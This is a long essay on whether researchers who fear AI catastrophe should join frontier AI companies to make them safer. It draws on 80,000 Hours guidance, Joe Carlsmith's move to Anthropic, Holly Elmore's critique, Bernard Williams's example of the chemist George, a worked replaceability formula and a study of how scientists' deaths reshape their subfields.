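# Joining a Research Field to Reduce Its Dangers: Can Insiders Change Its Direction?

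## What it means to enter a field in order to change it

People who fear where a line of research may lead can stay away from it, campaign against it from outside, or join it and try to make it safer. Physicists, biologists and neuroscientists have faced this choice, and it is now common in artificial intelligence (AI).

A computer science graduate who believes that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe might get a research job offer from a frontier AI company. These companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, develop the most capable AI models of their time. If she accepts, she will work with models that few outsiders can examine, near the people who decide what to build next. She will also contribute to a project that she thinks could end very badly, and she will receive a high salary and probably a stake in the company.

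*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) is a guide to this decision from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a social purpose. Its recommendation is "it's complicated". According to the guide, some safety, security and policy jobs at these companies are among the most useful anywhere, but the overwhelming majority of jobs there probably speed up the arrival of systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

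Some people accept such offers even though they think the enterprise is very dangerous. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith explained why he was leaving a grant-making organisation to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He estimated a double-digit percentage chance that this sort of technology destroys humanity's future, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safely.

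Whether a choice like his makes sense depends on whether people who join a field to make it safer can change what it does, whether anyone acts on their warnings, and how often the field changes them instead.

### Insiders, entrants and the direction of a field

Research is dangerous if its results or products could cause large-scale harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. A virus can escape from a laboratory, a hostile group can follow a published method, and an AI system might act in ways that its makers cannot stop. Such research can still be worth doing.

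An insider is someone who does research in a field, or holds a post in an organisation that does, whatever their reason for joining. An entrant is an insider who joined mainly to make the field less dangerous. The graduate would be an entrant. A colleague who came for the mathematics and started to worry five years later is an insider but not an entrant. Scientists who raise alarms have often been like that colleague, so their histories are good evidence on whether warnings work but much weaker evidence on whether joining a field to make it less dangerous is worthwhile.

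The direction of a field consists of the questions it works on, the methods it uses, how fast it works and the limits it works under. One of these can change without the others. For example, a company may add a safety test before each release, which is a new limit, but keep building larger models at the same speed. So anyone who claims that an entrant changed a field should say which of these changed.

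### Safety research that also raises capabilities

People usually sort AI research into capabilities research, which makes systems able to do more, and safety research, which is meant to make them less likely to cause harm. If every project were clearly one or the other, the graduate's problem would be much easier, because she could take the safety job and refuse the other one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows why that doesn't settle the question. First, people compare a language model's answers and mark the better one. Engineers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and reward so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The resulting system does more of what people ask and less of what they dislike.

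That gives people more control over models, and 80,000 Hours notes that researchers widely count RLHF as a technique for alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people intend. RLHF also makes models more useful. People buy and build on models that follow instructions, and the money pays for further models. 80,000 Hours accepts that RLHF has arguably sped up the whole field. It guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but adds that people disagree sharply over which projects do.

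*Reshaping the AI Industry*, a forum essay on how to turn AI researchers towards safety, makes the point more generally by treating alignment and capability as positively correlated. A model that behaves wildly in unfamiliar situations is unsafe, and it is also bad by the measures ordinary researchers care about. If this is right, someone who enters the field but insists on work with no effect on capabilities will have little to do.

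The labels can also become outdated. In its 2024 revision, the 80,000 Hours guide ranked jobs by how much they speed up AI, with training ever larger models at the top and work done after the initial training, such as fine-tuning, lower down. From late 2024, companies made their models much better at mathematics and programming by applying reinforcement learning after the initial training. Someone who had chosen a job in that area because it looked harmless would then have been doing some of the work that sped up AI the most, in the same job.

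### Four channels of influence

An entrant can affect a field's direction through four channels:

- Doing different research: a new employee studies how models fail instead of how to make them larger.
- Teaching, hiring and reviewing: a journal editor publishes papers that explain how models work, and so gives young researchers a reason to write them.
- Shaping an organisation's rules: a member of staff drafts the tests that a model must pass before the company releases it.
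- Warning with an insider's authority: a scientist tells a government that a system she helped to build is unsafe.

The case for doing different research from within a field rests mostly on access to resources. An employee of a frontier AI company may have stronger models, more computing power, better information and better collaborators than she would elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk* makes the same argument about science in general, that research on a danger often goes best inside a field that supplies the background knowledge, tools and colleagues. There may also be a lot of room for more safety research. *Reshaping the AI Industry* uses a ratio of one part safety research to 49 parts everything else. At that ratio safety takes 2% of the field's effort, so the hours spent on it would double if every researcher moved a further 2% of their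 time to it. The essay presents the ratio as uncertain and notes that doubling the hours would not double the progress.

Teaching, hiring and reviewing change a field more slowly, by changing what it rewards. The same essay criticized AI researchers for judging a paper mainly by how much it improves measured performance. It cited Distill, an online journal associated with the researcher Chris Olah, as an attempt to change this. Distill tried to attract newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and to ease the pressure to publish quickly. It had stopped publishing by the time of the essay, which listed it as a possible failure. One journal is weak evidence either way. Even when a field's tastes do change, they have many causes, so an editor's influence is hard to isolate.

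Insiders' influence is easier to trace when it produces written rules. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", which ties the development of more capable models to stricter safeguards. Within about a year OpenAI had its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework, and 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's example influenced both. If so, the people who wrote Anthropic's policy had some effect on three companies. In the same guide, 80,000 Hours credits company staff with a part in the 2023 American executive order on AI, but notes the concern that such work lets companies shape the law that governs them and their competitors. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so an election can undo this kind of influence.

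People take a warning more seriously when the speaker has standing in the field. Successful academics can advise governments or argue in public, and a company researcher can speak about systems that nobody outside has seen. Standing helps within an organisation too, and the guide says criticism carries far more weight when it comes from someone who is very good at the job. But it also predicts that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will in many cases make no difference or will backfire, and it advises readers not to take a job mainly in the hope of changing a company's culture or decisions. The guide still warmly recommends some of these jobs because of the research and security work an employee does directly, and it treats any influence over colleagues as a bonus.

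### Exit, voice and loyalty

If the graduate joins and then comes to think that the company is behaving recklessly, she can leave, try to change its behaviour, or do both. The standard terms for these options come from the economist Albert Hirschman's book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which deals with customers, citizens and members of organisations of all kinds. *Exit and voice* (Hirschman, 2008) later defined exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship, and voice as the attempt to improve the relationship through communication. An employee uses both when she resigns and then explains in public why she did.

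A short teaching summary, Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, notes that exit ends a person's complicity in what the group does and can also push the group to change by signalling discontent. Voice is often harder and more stressful than exit, but it carries more information, since a resignation letter without reasons leaves managers to guess what went wrong.

Loyalty, in Hirschman's scheme, is an attachment to the organisation that makes a dissatisfied member slower to leave. It gives her a reason to stay and argue, and her threat to leave counts for more because everyone knows she would rather stay. Without loyalty, the members who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation loses the people who would have complained. But loyalty can also keep someone in her post long after argument has stopped working.

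Hirschman also observed that nobody can fully withdraw from an organisation whose products affect everybody, a point that fits dangerous research closely. A researcher who leaves an AI company because she thinks its systems threaten the world would still be exposed to any harm they cause. This gives her a reason to stay and try to change the company, which a restaurant's unhappy customer doesn't have.

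Money can keep people in a job as effectively as attachment does. 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should because their pay rewards them for staying, known as "golden handcuffs". Carlsmith accepted Anthropic shares for the time being and acknowledged the conflict of interest, since a decision in favour of safety, especially one to drop out of the AI race, could cost shareholders a great deal. Companies can also use money to discourage people from leaving and then speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company.

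Such costs may affect whether leaders listen. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a political science article that revisits Hirschman's book after fifty years, argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but are less responsive when leaving is possible but difficult. An employee who would give up a large sum by resigning seems to be in that middle position. However, the article is about public goods, and its argument may not apply to companies.

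### Influence compared with what would have happened anyway

Suppose the graduate joins, presses for a new safety test, and sees the company adopt it four months later. If the company would have adopted the same test after a year anyway, her effect was eight months of earlier testing, minus whatever the rest of her work did to speed up the company's model development.

The general standard is a subtraction:

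Effect of joining = harm expected if she declines − harm expected if she joins.

A positive result means that joining reduces harm. One term covers everything that follows if she joins, and the other covers everything that follows if she declines. If she declines, the company may hire someone else who does much the same work (the question of replaceability), and she will do something else with her time, perhaps at a government institute or a nonprofit that tests AI models. Only one of these courses of events happens, so nobody can observe the difference directly.

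Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows how much a judgement of insiders' influence can depend on what would have happened without them, which no one can observe. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum essay, defends the safety researchers who developed the method against the charge of doing harm. One commenter argued that others would have built RLHF without them. In this account, the team behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. The commenter also argued that if companies had done without RLHF, the most likely reason would have been that cruder methods worked just as well.

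Another commenter under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* took the opposite view, crediting most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF as roughly the only difference from the earlier model GPT-3. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT's launch had done as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of new investment. The essay had argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, works nearly as well as RLHF. The commenter's premise is too strong, because ChatGPT also ran on a newer underlying model and OpenAI offered it free in a chat window. But neither side had measurements, and both had to imagine what would have happened without RLHF.

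An entrant who excuses the harm from her work by arguing that others would have done it anyway cannot fairly claim the benefits as her own. If RLHF was bound to appear, the safety researchers deserve little blame for speeding up AI and equally little credit for making models easier to control.

The right comparison also differs from person to person. *Reshaping the AI Industry* proposes that persuading an AI researcher to change topic does good if the new topic advances safety somewhat and raises capabilities no faster than the old one did. That test is easy to pass for someone who already builds larger models. The same project could fail it for the graduate, who might otherwise have worked at a nonprofit with no effect on capabilities.

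The same difficulty affects the question of whether a field changes the people who enter it. Suppose a survey found that AI company staff worry less about catastrophe than researchers elsewhere do. This could be a selection effect, caused by who joins and who stays, if worried people turn the jobs down or quit. It could also be a treatment effect, in which being inside changes people. People can change for good reasons, such as new evidence, or through absorption, which means adopting a field's norms and beliefs because of social or financial pressure rather than argument. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what the same people would have believed had they stayed out.

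No kind of evidence fully supplies the missing comparison. Theoretical arguments can identify the quantities that matter, such as how good the next candidate is, but not their values. Statistical studies can find patterns across thousands of careers, but people who enter a field differ from those who don't. Experiments can place a newcomer in some laboratories and compare the results with those in others, though usually only briefly and on a small scale. Case histories can trace how a particular warning reached a particular decision, but not how often warnings succeed, because historians write more about the dramatic ones. Surveys and fieldwork record what insiders believe and how newcomers learn to talk and think, but unless they follow the same people from before they joined, they can rarely separate the effects of joining from differences in who joins.

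## Theoretical arguments about what one more insider changes

Philosophers often discuss this choice through George, an imaginary chemist from *Utilitarianism* (1973). In that book, J. J. C. Smart defends and Bernard Williams attacks utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does most for everyone's welfare.

George has just finished his doctorate and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job at a laboratory that studies chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot take it, because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him. He also knows that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He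 is offering to help George partly because this rival alarms him.

### Integrity and a consequentialist reply

Williams thought a utilitarian would have to tell George to accept the job, and would find the answer obvious, because George's family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams himself thought the answer was wrong.

Williams's objection starts from the idea that each of us is responsible for our own actions in a way that we aren't for other people's. If George refuses and the rival speeds up the research, George could have prevented it, but the rival does it, for his own reasons. People also have what Williams called commitments, projects or causes they identify with so deeply that their lives are partly about them. Opposing chemical weapons could be one. A utilitarian has to count George's commitment as one satisfaction among many and set it aside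 when total satisfaction would be greater without it, which happens in this case only because of what the rival wants. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's convictions and actions.

Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other example, a traveller called Jim meets a captain who is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but who will free nineteen of them if Jim kills one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should do it. Someone who fears a global catastrophe from AI has even more at stake than Jim, which favours joining the field, but they can't know, as Jim does, exactly what will happen if they refuse.

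A consequentialist (someone who judges acts by their outcomes, as utilitarians do) can reply that commitments have consequences too. George's opposition to these weapons affects how he votes, which protests he joins and what he says to other chemists, perhaps for decades. If the job would destroy that commitment, George should accept only if the benefit outweighs the loss. Sometimes it will, and the consequentialist says that if George then refuses, he keeps his integrity but people die because the weapon arrived sooner. Williams would reject this framing, because he thought George should not have to treat his deepest convictions as one more item to weigh.

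The objection has less force against many entrants than against George, who would be doing the weapons research himself and could do good only by working slowly. A researcher who joins a company's safety team to study how its models fail is acting on her commitment. She gets closer to George's position if her managers move her to building larger models and she stays because someone keener would replace her.

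### The case for entering, premise by premise

The older chemist's argument resembles most arguments for entering a dangerous field. Written out in full, the case for entering has five premises:

- The work will go ahead whether or not the entrant joins.
- She will do it more safely than the person who would otherwise have the post.
- The post will give her influence, or career capital, meaning skills, contacts and reputation that she can use later.
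- She will stay committed to safety once she is inside.
- She gives up nothing better by joining.

Williams made several of these true by stipulation. The older man happens to know who the next candidate is and how keen he is, and George's alternative is unemployment. Real applicants have to guess. They also don't need every premise to be fully true, since a large benefit in one place can make up for a shortfall in another. A formula shows how they combine:

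Gain from joining = (s − a) − d(s′ − a′) − o

Here s is the harm that the entrant's safety work prevents, including whatever she achieves through influence or in later jobs, and a is the harm she does by speeding up dangerous work. For the person who would replace her, these quantities are s′ and a′. The chance that declining the job brings in a replacement is d, and o is the good she would do in the best alternative job. All of these except d must be in the same units of harm. The formula is the subtraction from the previous section with its parts written separately.

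As an invented example, let s = 3, a = 2, s′ = 0.5, a′ = 2.2, d = 0.8 and o = 1. The entrant's own work is worth 3 − 2 = 1. Her replacement's work would be worth 0.5 − 2.2 = −1.7, and there is an 80% chance that he would take her place, so its expected value is −1.36. Joining avoids that loss, so after subtracting o the gain is 1 + 1.36 − 1 = 1.36, and she should join.

Now suppose that absorption cuts her safety benefit from 3 to 1. The gain falls to −0.64 and she should stay out. Different values of d give these results:

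| Chance of a replacement (d) | Gain with s = 3 | Gain with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | −1.15 |
| 0.8 | 1.36 | −0.64 |
| 1 | 1.7 | −0.3 |

With s = 3, the whole gain comes from keeping the replacement out, because if nobody would replace her, she does exactly as much good inside as in the alternative job. With s = 1, joining does harm even if someone else would certainly have taken the position. At d = 0.8, she can lose about 45% of her safety benefit before the gain disappears. The case for entering therefore depends heavily on how much people change once they are inside, which has to be studied through surveys and fieldwork.

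Whatever numbers go into the formula, if the replacement would do exactly what the entrant does (s′ = s and a′ = a), the gain becomes (1 − d)(s − a) − o. When the work does more harm than good, a high chance of replacement reduces the net harm she adds but can never turn it into a net benefit. So "someone else would do it anyway" may excuse taking a harmful job, but she has a reason to take one only if she would do better than the replacement.

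A good replacement weakens the case for joining further. George's rival is a zealot, but safety teams attract people who worry about safety, so an applicant to one will often be competing with people much like herself. If the replacement has s′ = 2.5 and a′ = 2, and everything else stays as in the first example, the gain is 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4.

### Whether someone else would take the job

Economists have a simple way to estimate d. It assumes a market with many employers and many similar workers, in which pay adjusts until the number of people who want the jobs equals the number employers want to hire. When pay rises by 1%, the supply elasticity is the percentage increase in the number of willing workers, and the demand elasticity is the percentage decrease in the number of workers employers want.

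When one worker withdraws, employers are a person short and pay rises slightly. The higher pay attracts some new workers and also persuades employers to do without some. The share of the gap that new workers fill is

d = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

With a supply elasticity of 4 and a demand elasticity of 1, d is 4/5, so for every five people who decline, employers find four replacements and leave one post unfilled. The laboratory in George's story has a single vacancy that it will fill at any wage, so its demand elasticity is zero and d is 1. If nobody else can do the work at any wage, the supply elasticity is zero and so is d.

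Frontier AI companies don't fit this market well. A few employers compete for rare researchers whose abilities differ enormously, and many applicants care about more than pay. The formula is still a useful correction to the assumption that a long queue of applicants means d must be 1.

80,000 Hours makes a similar correction in its review of jobs at frontier AI companies, updated in August 2024, and considers the argument from replaceability fairly weak. Hiring is imperfect, but someone who gets an offer has some reason to think she would do the work better than the runner-up, and so do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent, so that an extra researcher adds to the total work done. 80,000 Hours adds that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and that there is a strong common-sense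 case against doing harmful work yourself even if it would happen anyway.

In the formula, these points mean that d is well below 1 and that a may be larger than a′. Suppose the entrant in the first example is more skilled than her replacement, so that a is 2.4 and a′ is 2. The gain drops from 1.36 to 0.8 but stays positive because her safety work is worth much more than his. If she instead takes an ordinary capabilities job, where her safety benefit is only 0.5, the same as the replacement's, the gain is −1.7. This fits the review's advice to avoid most jobs that don't directly target risk, unless the applicant has great trust in the company.

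The review's remark that replaceability is too hard to model seems right for exact numbers, and the formula leaves out some effects that could be large. The rival whom George keeps out will presumably find work somewhere else, and if he is just as zealous at another weapons laboratory, George has prevented almost nothing. In the invented example, that would amount to setting d to zero, and the gain would disappear. A similar correction applies to the alternative job. If the entrant turns down a nonprofit that tests AI models, the nonprofit may hire someone nearly as good, so o should include only what she would add beyond that person's work. Someone who allows for replacement at the company but not at the nonprofit will underestimate the case for joining.

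### Whether the post brings influence or career capital

80,000 Hours thinks that influence over a company's culture should not be a big reason to join. George does good in the laboratory only if he works slowly, which also makes him unlikely to gain his colleagues' respect or a say in what the laboratory does next. Someone who takes a capabilities job has the same problem, because the better she is at it, the more seriously colleagues take her criticism, but the more she speeds up the work she is worried about. She would face less of this conflict, if any, in a safety or security job.

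Career capital is a stronger reason to join. According to 80,000 Hours, it can matter more than direct impact for someone at the start of a career, because junior staff achieve little directly and have decades to use what they learn. Its review ranks frontier AI companies among the best places to gain career capital, but also warns that governments and independent testers of AI models may be wary of former company employees, especially those who still own shares. Part of what someone gains at a company could therefore count against them if they later want to regulate AI.

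Some people would go further and take a mildly harmful job now to do more good later. The review treats this argument with caution, because it can be used to justify almost anything, but doesn't rule it out. It quotes a calculation based on the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would increase that number by 1/6,000. By this reasoning, the harm from one person's capabilities work must be tiny, while the benefit of having an experienced person who cares about safety could be much larger.

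This calculation treats all authors as equal contributors, but most of them do not work on the largest models. It also compares a fraction of the total acceleration with an unmeasured benefit. One six-thousandth of the acceleration of a technology that could kill billions of people might still be a great deal of harm. The benefit could exceed that harm, but showing that it does would require a separate argument.

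### How much harm acceleration does

Estimates of a depend on why speed is dangerous. The usual reason is that faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. A contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert answers on whether to take jobs that advance AI capabilities, imagined a problem that would take 20 years to solve without an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) to study, and 10 years with one. The contributor also supposed that someone would cause a catastrophe five years after AGI was invented. Researchers could then do half of the work in those five years. The other half would take 10 years without AGI, so they would have to start at least 10 years before it arrived. Anyone who makes AGI arrive sooner leaves them less time for that half.

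Some acceleration may be harmless or even useful. In its company review, 80,000 Hours describes a possible hardware overhang: if researchers slow down while the world's supply of computing power keeps growing, they may later be able to build much larger systems in a short time, and society would have less experience with the intermediate ones. A responsible company that moves faster might also keep less careful competitors out of the market. 80,000 Hours still considers it a reasonable rule of thumb to avoid work that mainly accelerates progress towards AI that would transform the world. The overhang argument could justify speeding up early and slowing down later, but an employee who joins for that reason has no control over when her company slows down.

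### The 80,000 Hours poll

For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to roles that also advance AI capabilities. It chose people who were well informed and known to hold a range of views. It received 11 answers and published them in full without names. The answers appear to date from before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when AI companies were much smaller.

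Four of the 11 were against such work by default. One said that nobody had a plan for preventing AGI from destroying the world, and that this made it unacceptable to publish advances or draw investors into the field. Another accepted capabilities research only if it followed from work on alignment and stayed private. The remaining two told readers to be sceptical, or very careful, but left room for exceptions.

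Three were broadly favourable because they thought that one engineer or researcher usually adds little to capabilities, and that the skills, contacts and influence gained are worth more. One of them still warned against senior jobs in fundraising or publicity, which can speed up a company greatly and teach little that is useful for safety.

The other four said it depended on the work or the person. One endorsed research that mixes safety with capabilities, though without high confidence. One favoured junior jobs for learning, but only for people who stay in touch with others who worry about the risks. One said that people can tell little about whether a project is harmful from the label "capabilities", and singled out work that makes it cheaper to train large models with a good understanding of the world. The fourth thought that capabilities work at a large company was probably worthwhile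 for someone who builds trust between the leading companies, and suggested a threshold: reducing one company's estimate of the chance that another would betray it by 1%, without deception. It is hard to see how an employee could tell whether she had done that.

The disagreement is partly about how much one person contributes to capabilities. The favourable answers assume that the contribution is small, but one opponent argued that talent in AI is extremely concentrated and that top researchers account for much of the progress single-handedly. Both could be right about different people, in which case the strongest candidates, whom companies most want to hire, would have the most reason to stay away from capabilities work.

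The respondents also disagreed about influence. One who answered favourably said that much of the value of safety researchers comes from their influence on colleagues and organisations rather than from their research. This is nearly the opposite of the advice in the company review, which 80,000 Hours based partly on this poll.

The poll shows that well-informed people who took the danger seriously could reach opposite conclusions, mostly because they gave different values to the same few quantities. The counts do not measure expert opinion, because 80,000 Hours chose the people partly for their differences, half of them did not reply, and a few answers would fit in more than one group.

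### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* defends Joe Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic, where he was due to start in mid-November 2025. Much of his case depends on the particular job. He was going to work on the written description of how Claude should behave, and he thought his background suited him to it unusually well. After years of writing about AI development from a distance, he also wanted to learn how it works in practice, and he expected this to be valuable even if he later left.

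Carlsmith himself raised the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their written descriptions, in which case a better description would help very little. He gave this some weight but thought that even an obedient system could cause a catastrophe if its instructions were bad, and that the description also matters for other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power.

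He thought that Anthropic as a whole probably does more good than harm. It does harm by intensifying competition and shortening the time available, but he gave more weight to the benefits: a leading company can study dangerous behaviour in its own models, share the evidence, set an example for others and support regulation. He felt worse about the industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he noted that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and that he was less sure of the conclusion than he would like to be.

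Critics also argue that people who want to restrain AI development should work outside the companies that have an incentive to resist restraint. Carlsmith agreed that restraint is extremely important, but thought that someone must also learn how to make advanced systems safe, since that is largely what a delay would be for. He had a weaker answer to the worry that Anthropic already employs too large a share of the people who work on AI safety, which could make them think alike and leave other organisations short of staff, and he accepted that he would add to the problem.

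Carlsmith did not publish his estimate of what he could achieve elsewhere, so readers cannot check whether joining was a net gain in his case. This is the most important gap in his public argument. A commenter on his essay suggested that he could have had a large effect as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty on AI.

Carlsmith discusses replaceability mostly at the level of companies. He thinks the known benefits of superintelligence do not justify the risk of building it with current knowledge, and that the only viable justification is that someone else may build it anyway. Each company can say this about the others, and each may be right, but together they produce the outcome they all describe as unavoidable. He proposes binding all of them through coordination and enforcement. He does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own in the meantime, because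 some competitors have made clear that they would continue regardless.

### The case for refusing all such jobs

In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Holly Elmore argues that safety-minded employees of frontier AI companies should quit. She thinks placing such people at OpenAI made some sense in 2016, when the company was small and its culture was still forming. She argues that since ChatGPT showed how valuable the product was, a single newcomer to a company of a thousand people has had no real chance of changing its course, and is instead changed by the company.

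A commenter asked whether the companies would become more dangerous if their safety-minded staff left together and less concerned people replaced them. Elmore expected almost nothing to change, because the companies would follow their own plans with or without particular people. In the formula's terms, she thinks s and s′ are both close to zero. Another commenter found that hard to reconcile with the high salaries. A third replied that employees could be very useful to a company's business without making the company any safer.

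If individual employees make so little difference to what a company does, they also do little harm by working there, so Elmore's case has to rest, as she says it does, on what they could do outside. In her view, the real harm is that company jobs keep people quiet about the danger. Employees may have signed confidentiality agreements, their friends don't want to offend them, and other people hope for a job at one of the companies. An ordinary comparison of one job with another leaves out this harm, because some of the people who stay quiet never join a company.

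Her critics replied that people who want government jobs in AI policy face at least as much pressure to be careful about what they say. They also pointed out that a job at a company can give someone a better platform and more expertise. In their view, Elmore's argument shows that some people should keep their distance from the companies, but not that everyone should. They seem right about silence, because a movement can have both insiders and outsiders as long as the insiders' friends feel free to criticise them.

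Another critic, who advises software engineers, always answers "no" when they ask whether to work at a frontier AI company. The critic gives the same answer about safety jobs, arguing that most safety work at these companies either improves the next product or gives the company an excuse to continue. To change a company's course, an employee would have to reach a position of influence, keep her own views while doing so, push against the company's financial interests and withstand the reaction. Whistleblowing is not much more promising, because companies show their most sensitive information to senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and the evidence that alarms her may not convince outsiders.

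The same critic argues against the career capital argument on the grounds that frontier AI companies hire so selectively that anyone who gets a research offer is probably already good enough to do valuable research elsewhere. This is a good point about experienced researchers, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith, who wanted to learn about the companies themselves and could not easily do that from outside.

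Defenders of safety jobs reply that someone has to apply safety research to the systems that companies build. If every concerned researcher refuses these jobs, outsiders may discover a method that nobody inside the companies knows how to use or wants to adopt. Defenders also argue that even a very small increase in the chance of a good outcome would be an enormous achievement for one person. The critic answers that ordinary engineers could apply a good method if outsiders published one, and that a safety employee may shorten the time available for finding it. Raising a company's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points is worthwhile only if her work does not reduce everyone else's chances by as much.

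The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether companies can make advanced AI safe by careful work on their own models, and whether an enforced halt is achievable. People who think careful work can succeed expect a safety employee to achieve something. People who think that only an enforced halt would help regard her work as almost worthless and expect campaigning to do more. Elmore points out that countries have negotiated nonproliferation treaties before. A commenter on her essay objected that a treaty to pause AI would be harder to achieve than any of those, because AI is an immensely valuable commercial technology as well as a military one. Thinking about jobs can't settle either question, but anyone who takes a safety job is acting on an assumption about the answers.

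### Complicity in what the organisation does

An entrant could do a great deal of good inside a company and still share responsibility for what the company does. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin examine this shared responsibility, usually called complicity, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), which draws on the dilemmas of humanitarian aid workers. For example, an aid agency that feeds people in a refugee camp may also be feeding the militia that controls the camp.

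Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity comes in degrees, depending on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her own part, how much that part adds to the wrong and whether she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They also hold that complicity counts against an action but does not always make it wrong overall. The aid agency may be right to stay, although it should recognise that it is helping the militia and keep looking for ways to help it less.

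On this view, someone who protects an AI company's models from theft helps the company survive, but her work mainly keeps a dangerous system away from other people. A colleague who raises money for larger models, by contrast, contributes directly to what critics object to. 80,000 Hours similarly guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial no matter how irresponsible the company is, but that working in its communications department is not.

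Carlsmith also argues that a judgement about an organisation doesn't settle the judgement about everyone in it. He starts from the assumption that an employee strengthens whatever her organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful organisation is usually harmful. But an individual's work can have the opposite effect, and he thinks this is true of some safety researchers he knows, including some at institutions he considers worse than Anthropic. He adds that good results alone don't settle whether such work is morally permissible. He has a reasonably strong intuition that it is permissible for at least some people, but he doesn't claim to have proved it.

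Whether it is permissible to join also depends on what happens when many people reason in the same way. The formula treats everyone else's choices as fixed, which is usually reasonable for one applicant. But if a thousand applicants each reason that someone else would take the job, that someone else is another of those applicants. If they all refused, the company might run short of good candidates, d would fall, and the public would see how seriously they took the danger. One of the opponents in the 80,000 Hours poll made this last point, giving the loss of that public example as a reason not to join. Carlsmith mentions the related idea that people should act on the policy they would want everyone in their position to follow. For capabilities jobs, that idea favours refusal, at least if enough people would go along with it. For safety jobs the answer is less clear, because if every worried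 researcher refused, the companies might keep building with nobody on staff whose main concern was the risks.

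## Statistical studies of who changes a field's direction

Theory cannot settle how much one person's presence changes what a field works on, so economists and sociologists of science have looked for answers in publication databases, which record who wrote about what, when and with whom. They cannot assign scientists to fields at random, so the most convincing study uses scientists' deaths, which usually have little to do with the state of the research.

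### What happens when a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested this idea on academic life science. They began with 12,935 elite scientists, about 5% of the profession in the United States, who had large grants, many citations, patents or major honours. Of these "stars", 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

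The economists wanted to measure who cites and works with whom, so they needed a definition of a subfield that did not depend on either. They took each paper from a star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm in PubMed, the main index of medical research, found articles on similar topics, using words in titles and abstracts and keywords that professional indexers assign. The articles found for one paper made up one subfield.

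For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz died of cancer in 2003. One of his last papers, about how yeast forms spores, had 72 related articles, which made up one of his 12 subfields. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total, and the average subfield had 76 articles by the time its star died. These subfields are very small compared with machine learning or virology.

Each subfield also needed a comparison. The economists looked in the same journal and year for papers whose last author was a living star of similar age, and kept those with similar numbers of authors and citations. One match for the yeast paper was a study of hepatitis C. This produced 31,142 control subfields, each of which received its match's year of death as an imaginary date. In simplified form, the effect of a death is

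1 + effect = (papers per year after ÷ before, where the star died) / (papers per year after ÷ before, where the star lived)

The full calculation also adjusts for the calendar year, the subfield's age and permanent differences between subfields. It excludes the stars' own papers, so measured output does not fall merely because a star has stopped writing.

After a star scientist died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers before the death. In a subfield with 100 papers a year, their output would fall from 11 to about 9, while other people's would rise from 89 to about 97. The study's estimate for total output was a rise of about 5%, but it was too imprecise to rule out no change. Research grants followed the same pattern.

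Both effects grew over the following years. The two groups of subfields had followed similar paths before the deaths, which makes it less likely that the stars' subfields were already changing for some other reason. The main results also held when the economists analysed sudden deaths and deaths after long illnesses separately.

The additional papers were often important ones, at least by the number of citations they later received:

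| Paper's rank among all papers of its year, by later citations | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The first three changes are too small to distinguish from zero. The rest are not.

The new papers dealt with central topics in the subfield but brought in ideas from outside it. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14%, while the number that cited at least some of it did not increase. The new work also drew on more recent research. It rarely overturned what people already believed, and Azoulay and colleagues describe many small revolutions rather than one large one.
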